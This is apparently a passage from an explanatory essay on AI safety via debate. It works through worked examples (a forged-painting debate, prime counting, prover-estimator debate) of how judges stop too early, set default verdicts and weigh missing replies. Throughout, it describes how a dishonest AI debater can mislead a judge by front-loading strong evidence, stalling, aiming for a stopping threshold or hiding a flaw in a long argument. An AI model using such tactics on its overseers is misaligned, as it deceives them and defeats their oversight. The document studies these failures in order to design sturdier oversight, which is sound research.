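Neither change gives the honest debater enough time to reveal all ten switches. If the judge can end the debate at any point, tossing a coin for the speaking order also doesn't determine who has the last word, because a judge who stops right after changing their mind gives the last word to the debater who just spoke.

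### How often should a judge be this surprised?

In the forum discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the light debate may not show a fault in debate, because a judge can reasonably be surprised again and again if the world is very surprising.

The numbers support this objection. By the judge's own probabilities, the chance that all ten switches are up is one in $10^{20}$. The last speaker can win with fewer, but it needs at least four. With three or fewer, the honest debater can reveal them all in its three turns, leaving its opponent none to reverse the result with. The chance of four or more is about two in a million. In all other cases, the honest debater wins whichever debater speaks last, so a judge with accurate probabilities would almost never see a debate like this one.

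Kovařík, replying as VojtaKovarik, agreed that being wrong in a very unlikely world is not a defect, but added that "biased judges can have unstable debates even in typical worlds." A judge with a wrong prior may consider a typical world very unlikely.

How much this matters in the light debate depends on how wrong the judge is. Suppose the judge still gives each switch a 1% chance of being up, but the real chance is higher.

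| Real chance that each switch is up | Share of three-round debates that the last speaker can decide |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002% |
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 50% | 83% |

A judge who is wrong by a factor of ten still does fairly well, which supports the reader's side of the argument. At 50%, the failure is normal, and the dishonest debater wins about 41% of the time when the order is random.

A judge with the correct prior would do no better in that last case, because every debate would end in a tie, but would know that the debate had settled nothing. The judge with the wrong prior ends every debate more than 90% sure, even when the answer is wrong.

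In the bridge example, too, a judge who thinks only 1% of unbolted joints are welded is right to worry about missing bolts if that figure is accurate. But if builders weld nearly all such joints, the judge will mistake a harmless oddity for a fatal problem almost every time a debater mentions a missing bolt.

The reader also argued that stalling works only because feature debaters can't challenge each other's claims. If they could, the honest debater could claim that every joint holds, and its opponent would have to say which joint it disputed. The honest debater would then need three turns for that joint instead of 18 for all six. VojtaKovarik accepted that challenges would remove these examples, but he expected similar problems to appear in other forms. He suggested that any given judge and set of rules probably limit how much a debater can explain, and that a true claim that needs more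 explanation than that will lose.

He offered this as an intuition and said he couldn't construct an example without a specific set of rules. If he is right, the honest debater's best option on such a question may be to argue that settling it would take too long.

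## Many small considerations and a judge who stops when convinced

Some true answers take a long time to defend because each supporting fact is weak on its own. A doctor may diagnose an illness from a dozen mild symptoms, none of which would convince anyone alone. Debate in its original form handles such answers poorly, because it follows a single line of argument and a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of its opponent's points. To address this, Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They also warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

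Kovařík and Carey set that last difficulty aside by assuming a judge who weighs every revealed fact correctly. Even this judge can choose the false answer if the debate ends too soon.

### Adding up independent evidence

In this version of feature debate, the question is how likely a claim is to be true, given all the facts. Each fact is independent evidence, meaning that if you already knew whether the claim was true, learning one fact wouldn't help you predict the others. Kovařík and Carey consider this assumption a reasonable approximation for choosing a car by its pros and cons, and an especially good one for questionnaire answers from unrelated people.

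Such evidence is easiest to add up in log-odds. A claim with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 95% has log-odds of about 2.9. Probabilities below 50% have negative log-odds, so 5% is about −2.9. When the judge learns a fact, the log-odds of the claim change by

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

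The strength of an argument is the size of the change it makes to the natural log of the judge's odds that the claim is true. A fact that is 2.7 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false adds about 1, whatever the judge has heard before.

Each debater reveals only facts that help its own side, and turns to irrelevant ones when it has no more. In N rounds, it can do no better than reveal its N strongest arguments. If the judge starts at log-odds $p_0$, and the strongest N arguments add up to $E_{\text{yes}}$ on one side and $E_{\text{no}}$ on the other, the judge ends at

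$$p_0 + E_{\text{yes}} - E_{\text{no}}$$

The speaking order doesn't affect this sum, so speaking last gives no advantage. This removes one source of dishonest wins. However, reversing the order, which exposed the error in the three-round light debate, can't expose one here, because both orders give the same result even if the judge is badly wrong.

The true answer is the probability the judge would reach after hearing every fact. The judge's error, measured in log-odds, is therefore the difference in strength between the evidence each side left unsaid. If both sides leave out equally strong evidence, the judge is exactly right, however short the debate was. The judge goes wrong when one side can fit much more of its case into N turns than the other.

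### Forty details against five oddities

In an invented example, two debaters argue over whether a genuine painting is a forgery. The honest debater can point to forty small details of style and technique, each with a strength of 0.25. This means each detail is about 1.28 times as likely to appear in a genuine painting as in a forgery. The dishonest debater can point to five oddities, such as an unusual pigment, each with a strength of 1. The judge starts at even odds, and each debater can present one fact per turn.

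All the evidence together gives log-odds of 10 − 5 = 5, or a 99.3% probability that the painting is genuine. In a five-round debate, the dishonest debater presents its whole case but the honest debater presents only an eighth of its own, so the judge ends at log-odds of 1.25 − 5 = −3.75, or a 2.3% probability.

| Rounds | Unsaid evidence for "genuine" | Unsaid evidence for "forgery" | Judge's log-odds | Judge's belief in "genuine" |
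|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 8.75 | 0 | −3.75 | 2.3% |
| 15 | 6.25 | 0 | −1.25 | 22% |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 30 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 99.3% |

For the first five rounds, the debate moves the judge away from the truth. The honest debater needs fifteen more rounds to bring the judge back to even odds, and takes the lead only in round 21. A judge with time for fewer than twenty rounds would be right more often by tossing a coin.

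The judge would also have trouble noticing that anything was wrong. In rounds 5 to 9, the judge's belief that the painting is a forgery is 97.7%, 97.1%, 96.3%, 95.3% and 94.0%. Irving and colleagues' check for an unfinished debate is whether each new statement still swings the judge to the other side, and it would find no swings here. In log-odds, though, the judge moves towards the truth by 0.25 every round.

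The dishonest debater has an advantage because its evidence comes in a few large pieces. A looser word limit on each turn would reduce this advantage. If each turn had room for four facts, the dishonest debater would run out of oddities in round 2, while the honest debater could reveal four details in every round. The judge would still lean towards "forgery" at first, but the honest debater would take the lead in round 6 instead of round 21. A six-round debate would end at 73% for "genuine", compared with 2.9% when each turn holds one fact.

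### Stopping at 95%

Suppose there is no limit on rounds, but the judge ends the debate after the first round in which either answer reaches 95%. The judge is 90.5% sure that the painting is a forgery after round 3 and 95.3% sure after round 4, so the judge stops and sides with the dishonest debater. A fixed 30-round debate would have ended with the right answer.

One extra round after the judge asks to stop would not help. The dishonest debater would use it to reveal its fifth oddity, and the honest debater needs seventeen more rounds to take the lead.

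A threshold of 98% would work in this case, because the judge's belief in "forgery" never exceeds 97.7%. The judge would keep listening and reach the right answer after round 36. But a sixth oddity would raise that belief to 98.9%, and the judge would stop on the false answer after round 6, although the full evidence would still make "genuine" 98.2% likely. To choose a safe threshold, the judge would have to know how strong a case the dishonest debater can make before the honest one catches up.

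### Why the same threshold works for shuffled evidence

Stopping at a threshold is a sound statistical method. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s for quality control in factories, where an inspector tests items one at a time until there is enough evidence to accept or reject the batch. In such a test, a threshold of 95% keeps errors to about 5%.

A judge who is 95% confident that a painting is a forgery puts the odds at 19 to 1. If the judge started at even odds, any series of facts that raises the odds to at least 19 to 1 is at least 19 times as likely to come from a forgery as from a genuine painting. Summed over all such series, the chance of rejecting a genuine painting is at most one nineteenth of the chance of rejecting a forgery, and so at most about 5%. This limit holds even though the judge chooses when to stop, because every series that leads to rejection meets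 the 19-to-1 ratio at the moment the judge stops.

This argument assumes that nobody chose which facts the judge would hear first. If someone shuffled the 45 facts about the painting and read them out one by one, a judge who stopped at 95% confidence would settle on "forgery" only about 0.3% of the time. Most of those verdicts would come from shuffles in which at least four of the first eight facts were oddities, and only about one shuffle in 460 is like that. In the debate, the dishonest debater chooses four of the first eight facts and always picks oddities.

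The Monty Hall puzzle involves the same mistake. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the others to reveal a goat. If the host always reveals a goat behind a door the contestant didn't pick, switching wins two times out of three, even though the two closed doors may seem equally likely to hide the car. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, explain that the contestant has to consider how the host chooses a door as well as what is behind it. They admit that the probabilities needed for this are not always clear. They also show that the condition under which it is safe to ignore the method of selection seldom holds.

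A judge who accounted for selection could recover in round 6 of the painting debate. By then, the dishonest debater has run out of oddities and has to say something irrelevant, such as what the frame is made of. If any of the 35 relevant facts still hidden pointed to a forgery, the debater would have revealed it instead. A judge who knows which facts are relevant can conclude that none of the hidden ones helps the dishonest debater, and so work out what they are without hearing them. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model doesn't reason this way, and with threshold stopping, even a judge capable of it would already have ended the debate in round 4.

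A debater who knows the judge's threshold can also aim for it. Honryo's *Essays on Communication in Game Theory* studies a simpler case with one persuader and no opponent. The persuader reveals evidence one piece at a time and decides when to give up, the listener decides when to stop listening, and both lose something by waiting. In equilibrium, both have to act partly at random. But randomness would not help the judge of the painting much. If the judge picked a round from 1 to 40 at random before the debate and stopped there, the dishonest debater would still win about 49% of the time, because it leads for the first nineteen rounds.

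### Stopping when the trailing side cannot catch up

Kovařík and Carey propose a more careful way to end a debate early. It assumes that both debaters reveal their strongest arguments first, so that no later argument can be stronger than the latest one from the same debater. If the debate has a limit of N rounds and the trailing debater's argument in round n had strength s, that debater can gain at most

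$$(N - n) \times s$$

in the remaining rounds. The judge stops once this is too little to change the winner, which in the painting debate means too little to bring the log-odds back to 0.

With a limit of 15 rounds, the log-odds after round 3 are −2.25. The honest debater has twelve turns left, worth at most 12 × 0.25 = 3, so it could still win and the debate continues. After round 4, the log-odds are −3 and the honest debater's eleven remaining turns are worth at most 2.75, so it can no longer win. The judge stops and declares the painting a forgery.

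This saves eleven rounds without changing the verdict, since the full 15-round debate would have ended at 22% for "genuine". The verdict is still wrong, because the rule guarantees only the same verdict as the full N-round debate, and for this painting every limit below 20 rounds gives the wrong one.

Threshold stopping at 95% also ends this debate after round 4. If the limit is 30 rounds, the 95% judge still stops after round 4, but a judge following Kovařík and Carey's rule keeps listening because the honest debater could still gain 26 × 0.25 = 6.5. This judge stops after round 21, when the dishonest debater has fallen behind and its latest argument was worth nothing. The judge is then only 56% sure that the painting is genuine, but the verdict is right and the dishonest debater cannot reverse it.

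So the rule is a safe way to save time if the full debate would have been long enough. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) set a more demanding standard, that the rules of a debate should give the listener the best possible chance of reaching the right conclusion under given constraints. By that standard, the length of the full debate matters more than the rounds saved. Heckett and Conitzer also see value in ending debates as early as possible to save resources, but leave this for future research.

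### Do debaters have a reason to start with their strongest arguments?

In a debate of fixed length, debaters don't need to reveal their strongest arguments first. The judge adds up the same numbers in any order, so a debater could reveal its best N arguments from weakest to strongest and get the same result. Kovařík and Carey therefore have to assume that debaters start with their strongest arguments.

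A trailing debater that knows the stopping rule has a reason to present its strongest arguments first. If it opens with a weak one, the judge will underestimate its remaining arguments and may end the debate too soon. Suppose the honest debater also has a laboratory test with a strength of 4, which it saves for the last of 15 rounds. The full debate would end at 3.5 + 4 − 5 = 2.5, or 92% for "genuine". But the judge sees only details worth 0.25 each and stops after round 4, so the rule reverses the verdict it should have preserved.

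Threshold stopping creates a stronger incentive, and it favours the dishonest debater. If the dishonest debater revealed an oddity only every second round, the judge's belief in "forgery" would peak at 94% after round 9, just below the threshold, and the honest debater would win after round 32. If the dishonest debater reveals its oddities in consecutive rounds, it wins after round 4. The honest debater can't speed up its own win by reordering its details, because they are all equally weak.

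When arguments are not independent, a debater may instead save a strong objection for the last turn. It may also misjudge which of its arguments the judge will find strongest, especially if the judge is a person. In either case, a judge who relies on the rule could give up on a debater that has not yet made its best argument.

### How wrong could the judge still be?

The strength of the latest arguments can also limit how far the judge is from the truth. Suppose the answer depends on at most K features. After N rounds, the debaters have made 2N arguments, which seems to leave K − 2N features unheard. If each debater played its strongest arguments first, no unheard feature can be stronger than the latest argument on its side. Kovařík and Carey conclude that the judge's log-odds differ from the truth by at most

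$$s_{\max} \times (K - 2N)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the strength of the stronger of the two debaters' latest arguments.

This bound fails in the painting debate. There are 45 relevant features, so after 15 rounds K − 2N is 15. The honest debater's latest argument has strength 0.25 and the dishonest debater's has strength 0. The bound is therefore 3.75, but the judge is at −1.25, which is 6.25 away from the true value of 5.

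The mistake is to count every argument as relevant. The dishonest debater had only five relevant features to reveal, so ten of the thirty arguments were about irrelevant things like the frame. The debaters revealed 20 relevant features, which leaves 25 unheard, and 25 × 0.25 is exactly 6.25. The bound is correct if 2N is replaced by the number of relevant features revealed. The published version is safe only until a debater runs out of relevant arguments. For this painting, it would allow no error after about 23 rounds, when the judge is still only 68% sure of the truth.

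With the corrected count, the judge can use the bound. After round 15, the dishonest debater's latest argument had strength 0, so none of its unheard arguments can help it. The correct probability that the painting is genuine must lie between the judge's current 22% and 99.3%. A judge who reported that range would avoid declaring a genuine painting a forgery.

The judge can use the same count to correct the stopping rule, by asking what the trailing debater could gain from all the relevant features still unheard rather than just in its remaining turns. After round 4, 37 of these features remain. At 0.25 each, they could add 9.25 to the honest debater's side, far more than the 3 it needs, so the judge keeps listening. The debate stops at round 21, when the dishonest debater is behind and has nothing left to add. If debaters present their strongest arguments first, this rule gives the same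 verdict as the full evidence would.

However, it takes 21 rounds in the example, and the judge has to know how many relevant features there are. Overestimating K only makes the debate longer, but underestimating it can bring back the original error.

### When should a losing debater resign?

In the vacation example, the debate ends when the debater who is behind has nothing left to say and resigns. The painting debate would end correctly if its debaters were willing to do the same. The honest debater is behind after round 4 but knows it has 36 more details, so it continues. The dishonest debater falls behind in round 21 with no relevant facts left, and resigns.

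A dishonest debater has no reason to resign if resigning guarantees a loss and delay carries no penalty. To discourage losing debaters from taking risks, Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could award a score instead of naming a winner. If resigning fixed the score at its current level, the dishonest debater would want to resign in round 21, when the judge is 56% sure of the truth, before the judge's confidence rises to 99.3%. It would gain nothing by resigning if a resignation still counted as a complete loss.

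Economists have studied how the cost of continuing affects the decision to give up. In *The War of Information*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2012) model two parties in a political campaign that provide costly information to voters until both stop. In an earlier draft (Pesendorfer, 2006), only the party that is behind pays for more information, and it gives up once voters' belief that it is right falls to a threshold. That threshold approaches zero as the party's cost does, so a party that pays almost nothing hardly ever gives up.

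The levels at which the two parties quit determine how often the voter chooses correctly. If the voter starts at even odds and the parties quit at beliefs $q_1$ and $q_2$, the voter is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\alpha_1 \alpha_2}{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2}, \qquad \text{where } \alpha_i = 1 - 2q_i$$

If both parties quit at 5%, the voter is right 95% of the time. If one quits at 5% and the other at 40%, the voter is right only 66% of the time, and the party that quits at 5% wins 82% of campaigns although it is right in only half of them. A resignation rule can therefore favour whichever debater finds it easier to continue.

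These figures are probably too optimistic for AI debate, because Pesendorfer assumes the information is unbiased. In most of the analysis, the parties also know no more than the voter. An honest debater that followed the parties' example and quit once the judge's belief in its answer fell to 5% would give up on the painting after round 4, just when a judge with a 95% threshold would stop.

The draft also considers a trial in which the defendant knows whether he is liable and his opponent does not. In the equilibrium it examines, a defendant who is not liable never gives up and always wins, while a liable one sometimes drops out, so continuing is evidence that the defendant is not liable. It is evidence only because continuing is costly. If it were free, a liable defendant would have no reason to drop out, and the jury could learn nothing from his persistence.

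A fee like the one Barnes and Christiano introduced could make resignation work in the painting debate. Suppose the debater who is behind must either resign or pay for another round. Any fee would make the dishonest debater resign in round 21, provided it has no hope that the judge will make a mistake. But the honest debater has to pay about twenty times before it takes the lead, and it will do so only if each payment is less than about a twentieth of what it gains by winning.

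The fee would have to be much smaller for a case built from weaker pieces of evidence. If the honest debater had 400 details with a strength of 0.025 each, the full evidence would be just as strong, but the debater would have to pay the fee about 200 times to take the lead. The fee would then have to be less than half a percent of the gain from winning. A fee that works for one question could therefore make the honest debater resign on another, and the designer may not know in advance which kind of question is being debated.

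The experimenter can instead deduct points from the judge as the debate gets longer, as in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts (2023)*. This gives the judge a reason to end the debate, but the judge doesn't know whether the honest debater is about to catch up.

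## Rules that let a short debate settle a long argument

In feature debate, an honest debater may need 1,024 rounds to settle a question that depends on 1,024 facts, because it has to show the judge each one. Ten rounds can be enough if one debater can make a high-level claim about all the facts and the other can dispute any part of it.

### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of counting the primes below some large number. A person can check whether one number is prime, but there may be far too many to check. Alice states the total for the whole range and the count for its lower half, and the judge gets the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, because two correct halves would add up to the correct total. Bob names the half he disputes, and Alice splits it the same way. They continue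 until they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks.

Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes among the 1,024 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The correct count is 172, and she has wrongly included 1,001, which is 7 × 11 × 13. In each round, Alice splits the disputed range in half and Bob picks one of the halves.

| Rounds completed | Numbers in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
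| 0 | 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 3 | 896 to 1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 960 to 1,023 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 992 to 1,023 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 992 to 1,007 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1,000 to 1,007 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1,000 to 1,003 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1,000 to 1,001 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

The judge divides 1,001 by 7 and Bob wins. Wherever Alice had hidden the extra prime, Bob would have found it. If her total had been correct, she could have given the correct count for every half Bob named, and he would have lost. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a million numbers take 20 rounds.

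Debaters can split a long chain of reasoning in the same way. Alice states what the first half establishes, and Bob chooses which half to examine. To check a simulation, Alice gives the state at the midpoint and at the end, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on the chosen half until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues note that this works only if the simulation has no randomness.

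The critics' reply to feature debate includes a way to shorten the debate by repeatedly halving the dispute. For example, the debaters may disagree about a light that has 1,024 switches, where whether it is on depends on whether an odd number of them are up. Alice says whether the number is odd for each half of the switches, and the debaters then split the half they disagree about in the same way. This takes ten rounds instead of 1,024.

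The "and" question, which asks whether every fact in a set holds, is even easier if the debater who answers "no" has to name a fact that fails. In the debate over the ten-step proof, the dishonest debater would have to name a faulty step, so it could no longer win by talking about the typeface. All ten steps are valid, so the judge would check the named step and find nothing wrong. This would settle the question in one turn, however long the proof was.

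These rules work only if a single flaw is enough to lose. Irving and colleagues contrast this with competitive debating, where judges penalise a debater who leaves any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. They worry that people may find the single-flaw rule unnatural. For example, if Bob makes a moving argument and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still side with Bob because of the moving one.

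Irving and colleagues also tried high-level claims on a website where two people debate whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles, but each can reveal only one pixel to the judge. Alice might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. If she lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can expose her by revealing that pixel, so if he doesn't, he is in effect admitting that she is right. Irving and colleagues say that lying was extremely difficult if the players knew how to play, but they played only informally and give no win rates.

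### If the debate stops after six rounds

Suppose the prime debate is limited to six rounds, and at the end the debaters still disagree about the sixteen numbers from 992 to 1,007, where Alice counts two primes and Bob counts one. A judge who can check only one number can't tell who is right. If Bob says that 1,001 isn't prime, Alice, who never said it was, can agree and claim that the second prime is 1,003, which is actually 17 × 59.

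The judge needs a default verdict for such cases, and a dishonest debater can exploit either one.

- If an unresolved claim stands, Alice can win with a false total, because six rounds never narrow the dispute to a number the judge can check.
- If an unresolved claim fails, Bob can defeat a true total. He disputes one half after another without any reason, and the debate ends before Alice can prove him wrong.

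If the judge tosses a coin, the dishonest debater wins half of these debates. A judge who picks the more plausible count can do worse. About one number in seven near 1,000 is prime, so this judge would expect about two primes among sixteen numbers and would side with Alice.

Hiding the limit doesn't solve the problem either. If a debate had a 10% chance of ending before each round, only about 35% of debates would reach the tenth round, and the judge would still need a default ruling for those that ended earlier.

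Longer turns would help more. If Alice splits each disputed range into four parts instead of two, five rounds are enough. In general, with q parts per split and d rounds, the debate can settle a question about K items if

$$q^d \geq K$$

A debate over 1,024 numbers takes only two rounds if each round splits them into 32 parts. A designer who must limit the number of rounds can therefore loosen the word limit. If both limits are tight, the honest debater may not be able to finish.

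A debater can also argue that six rounds are too few, but the judge should accept this only if the debater can defend it. If Alice had claimed 600 primes, Bob could refute her in one turn by pointing out that 2 is the only even prime, so there can't be more than 513. She could not save her claim by arguing that a full count takes ten rounds. But no such shortcut shows whether the count is 172 or 173, so in that case the judge should accept that the debate is too short.

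### Checking one step of a complete calculation

Alice can avoid halving by writing out her whole calculation before Bob speaks. Bob then needs only one turn to mark a mistake. For this method, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved their limit of $\log_2 s + 3$ bits for $s$ gates.

The debate query complexity of a question is the smallest number of bits that is always enough for the judge to read. Each query reads one bit, either from the data the question is about or from what the debaters wrote, and the judge can choose each query after seeing the answers to the previous ones. This measure doesn't include the length of the debate.

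The proof works by cross-examination. Suppose Alice claims that the answer is 0 and writes down the result of every gate. If the true answer is 1, either her final result is 1, which contradicts her claim, or at least one gate's result doesn't follow from its inputs, because if they all did, the final result would be correct. Bob points to the contradiction or the faulty gate. If the true answer is 0, Alice can write down the correct results, and any gate that Bob marks will pass the check.

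In another version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters start at the final gate and point to one of its inputs, then to one of that gate's inputs, and so on down to a single fact. The judge reads one bit for each level and one for the fact. For an "and" question with 1,024 facts, the debater who answers "no" points left or right ten times to reach a fact that fails, so the judge reads 11 bits. This is the rule about naming a failing fact, with the fact's position written in binary, and no method can do better.

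Following the levels requires a lot of reading when a calculation is deep. With a million inputs, a million levels and a trillion gates, the judge might have to read about a million bits. If Alice instead writes out all the results and Bob marks one, the judge reads about 43 bits.

A question that depends on every one of a million bits of data takes at least 20 queries, since $\log_2$ of a million is just under 20. The guaranteed maximum is 23 for a calculation with a million gates and 43 for one with a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give only the minimum when they say that a question with a million bits of data takes around 20 queries, however complex the calculation. The maximums are still tiny, and a judge can't save much by making random spot checks, because the minimum falls by only about three even if the judge may be wrong a third of the time.

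It would also be hard to prove that a particular problem needs many more queries. A proof that a problem in NP with n bits of data needs at least $\log_2 n + 6$ queries would imply that any circuit solving it has at least 8n gates. The best such proof so far shows that about 5n are needed.

Cross-examination can also shorten the judge's work. If the judge would follow a known procedure that takes hours, Alice can write out every step of it and Bob can mark one that is wrong, so the judge checks only that step. With this argument, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if debate can settle a question with a judge who runs in polynomial time, it can also settle that question with a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. The argument doesn't apply to human judges, because nobody can write out a person's judgement step by step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens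 when the judge is a large language model whose workings the debaters can't inspect.

### Two reasons to read only a little

The judge in the painting debate also heard only part of the evidence, but stopped because they felt confident. The honest debater had 36 details left and would have objected if the judge had let it.

In cross-examination, the judge leaves far more unread. For an "and" question with 1,024 facts, the judge reads at most three of Alice's 1,023 results. But Bob has seen all of them and would win by pointing to any mistake, so his choice to mark only one is evidence that the others are correct. The judge can stop because of that evidence, regardless of how confident they felt before Bob spoke.

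Bob still has to wait until Alice has written out the whole calculation, which can take a very long time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a debate in which the judge reads $\ell$ bits never needs more than $2^\ell$ rounds of one bit from each debater, but for 23 bits that limit is still more than eight million rounds. Writing this much may be practical for an AI system, and the judge doesn't have to read it all.

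The proof also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries the judge needs when the debaters are less powerful, and whether debates between real language models would need so few.

### Which replies should count?

Choosing the right rules can also help when debaters can present only individual facts. Glazer and Rubinstein study a listener who must choose between two answers based on five equally important facts. Each fact supports one answer, and the right answer is the one supported by at least three. The debaters know all five facts, but the listener has time to hear only two. The debaters can't lie, and each can present only facts that help their own side.

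The five facts can combine in 32 ways, and a listener who always chose the same answer would be wrong in 16 of them. Glazer and Rubinstein number the facts from 1 to 5 and count the listener's mistakes under different rules.

| Rule | Mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater speaks and wins by presenting any two facts | 10 |
| One debater speaks and wins by presenting two neighbouring facts, such as 2 and 3 | 5 |
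| Both debaters present one fact at the same time, under the best possible rule | 5 |
| One debater speaks and wins by presenting two facts from {1, 2, 3} or both from {4, 5} | 4 |
| One debater presents a fact and the other replies, under the best possible rule | 3 |

A debater with three facts on its side must have at least two in the same group, so the two-group rule never rejects a right answer. A debater with only two facts wins wrongly if both are in the same group, as they are in four of the ten possible pairs. A rule that only counted facts would let all ten pairs win.

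In a debate with a reply, the best rule specifies which replies are adequate. The second debater must answer fact 1 with fact 2, fact 2 with 3 or 5, fact 3 with 4, fact 4 with 2 or 5, and fact 5 with 1 or 4. Suppose the first debater has facts 2, 3 and 5 on its side. It presents fact 2, the opponent has neither 3 nor 5, and the first debater rightly wins. The listener has heard at most two facts, but has learned from the missing reply that the opponent lacks facts 3 and 5. Simultaneous turns also remove the last-mover advantage, but they allow at least five mistakes because neither debater can respond to the other.

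People seem to draw similar conclusions from a missing reply. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine debating which of two television channels is better. The opponent has cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the student can reply with the report for either Wednesday or Thursday. Both reports favour the student's channel and are equally informative, but about 69% thought Wednesday's was the better reply. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners would take a reply about Thursday as an admission that Wednesday's report favoured the opponent's channel. They present these results as support for an intuition and call for more experiments.

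A judge might struggle to remember an arbitrary list of acceptable replies. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore consider a debate about five cities, two in the Far East and three elsewhere, in which the second debater must reply with a city from the same group. This rule is easy to state but leads to seven mistakes, compared with four when one debater speaks alone and must present two cities from the same group. Letting the opponent reply can therefore make the outcome worse if the rule for judging the reply is too crude.

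One rule avoids mistakes entirely. The first debater lists three facts that it says support its answer, and the opponent wins only by showing that one of them doesn't. A debater with the right answer can list three supporting facts, but a debater with the wrong answer has at most two, so its list must include one that doesn't support its answer. The listener sees proof of at most one fact, fewer than under any of the other rules. The improvement comes from letting a debater make a possibly false claim about several facts at once and letting the opponent challenge it.

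### When nobody can find the flaw

When the list has three facts, the opponent can easily find the false one, but neither debater can find the false claim in the long arguments that Barnes and Christiano reported.

For example, suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large random primes, but Alice claims that it is prime. Both debaters know she is wrong from running the Miller–Rabin test, a fast method for checking whether a number is prime. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. To name the range where her claim is false, Bob would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Halving the ranges doesn't help him, since he doesn't know which half to choose.

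The honest debater's best reply to a flawed long argument is that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, and Barnes and Christiano saw no way for the judge to tell the two cases apart. As in the prime debate that stopped after six rounds, the judge needs a default verdict, and a dishonest debater can exploit either default. Here, though, extra rounds don't help unless there are enough to go through the whole argument.

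The rules could require Alice to write out an argument so complete that it answers every plausible objection, but that would give up the saving that halving was meant to provide. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead changes Bob's task from finding the flaw to saying how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice first answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The debate then proceeds in rounds.

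1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. The rules compare Bob's earlier probability with what his new ones imply. Alice gains if he was wrong in the direction she named and loses if he was wrong in the other direction.
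4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the next round is about that.

In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, only one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob says each is 90% likely to be true and exactly one is false. If Alice chooses a subclaim and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. In the older form of debate, Bob would lose unless he found the false subclaim. Now Alice needs to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities, and she can't.

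Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that leave Alice almost nothing to exploit on average, using at most a limited multiple of her effort. That multiple can be large, because their bound includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for q subclaims, which exceeds a billion with ten subclaims. They therefore assume that Alice splits each claim into a small, fixed number of subclaims.

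### Arguments that survive small errors

The new rules make things harder for an honest prover. Suppose Alice presents a correct proof with ten steps, and a dishonest Bob says that each step is 90% likely to be valid and that exactly one is invalid. Each probability is only 0.1 too low, so Alice gains little by challenging any one of them. But Bob's claims together imply that the proof is certainly wrong.

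Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this with a condition called stability. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

$$P(\text{main claim judged wrongly}) \leq \rho \times \varepsilon$$

One example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when 40 out of 60 do. Ten of those 40, or a quarter, would have to be flawed to wipe out the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being flawed, the claim has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. Six hundred studies with the same proportions would also give a ρ of 4. For a proof, ρ equals the number of steps, because one invalid step ruins it. For the light with many switches, ρ equals the number of switches, because a mistake about any switch reverses the answer.

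Every argument with q subclaims meets the condition with ρ = q, so the condition is useful only if it also holds for a much smaller ρ. The value of ρ determines how strongly the rules reward the truth. With d levels of subclaims, it takes about $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful training signal, compared with $q^d$ in ordinary debate if Bob has to choose subclaims at random. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, that is about 64 debates if ρ is 4, but 1,000 if ρ is 10, the same as in ordinary debate. Repeatedly halving an "and" question doesn't reduce the number either. With 1,024 facts, there are two subclaims at each of ten levels, so ρ is 2 and it still takes about $2^{10}$ = 1,024 debates.

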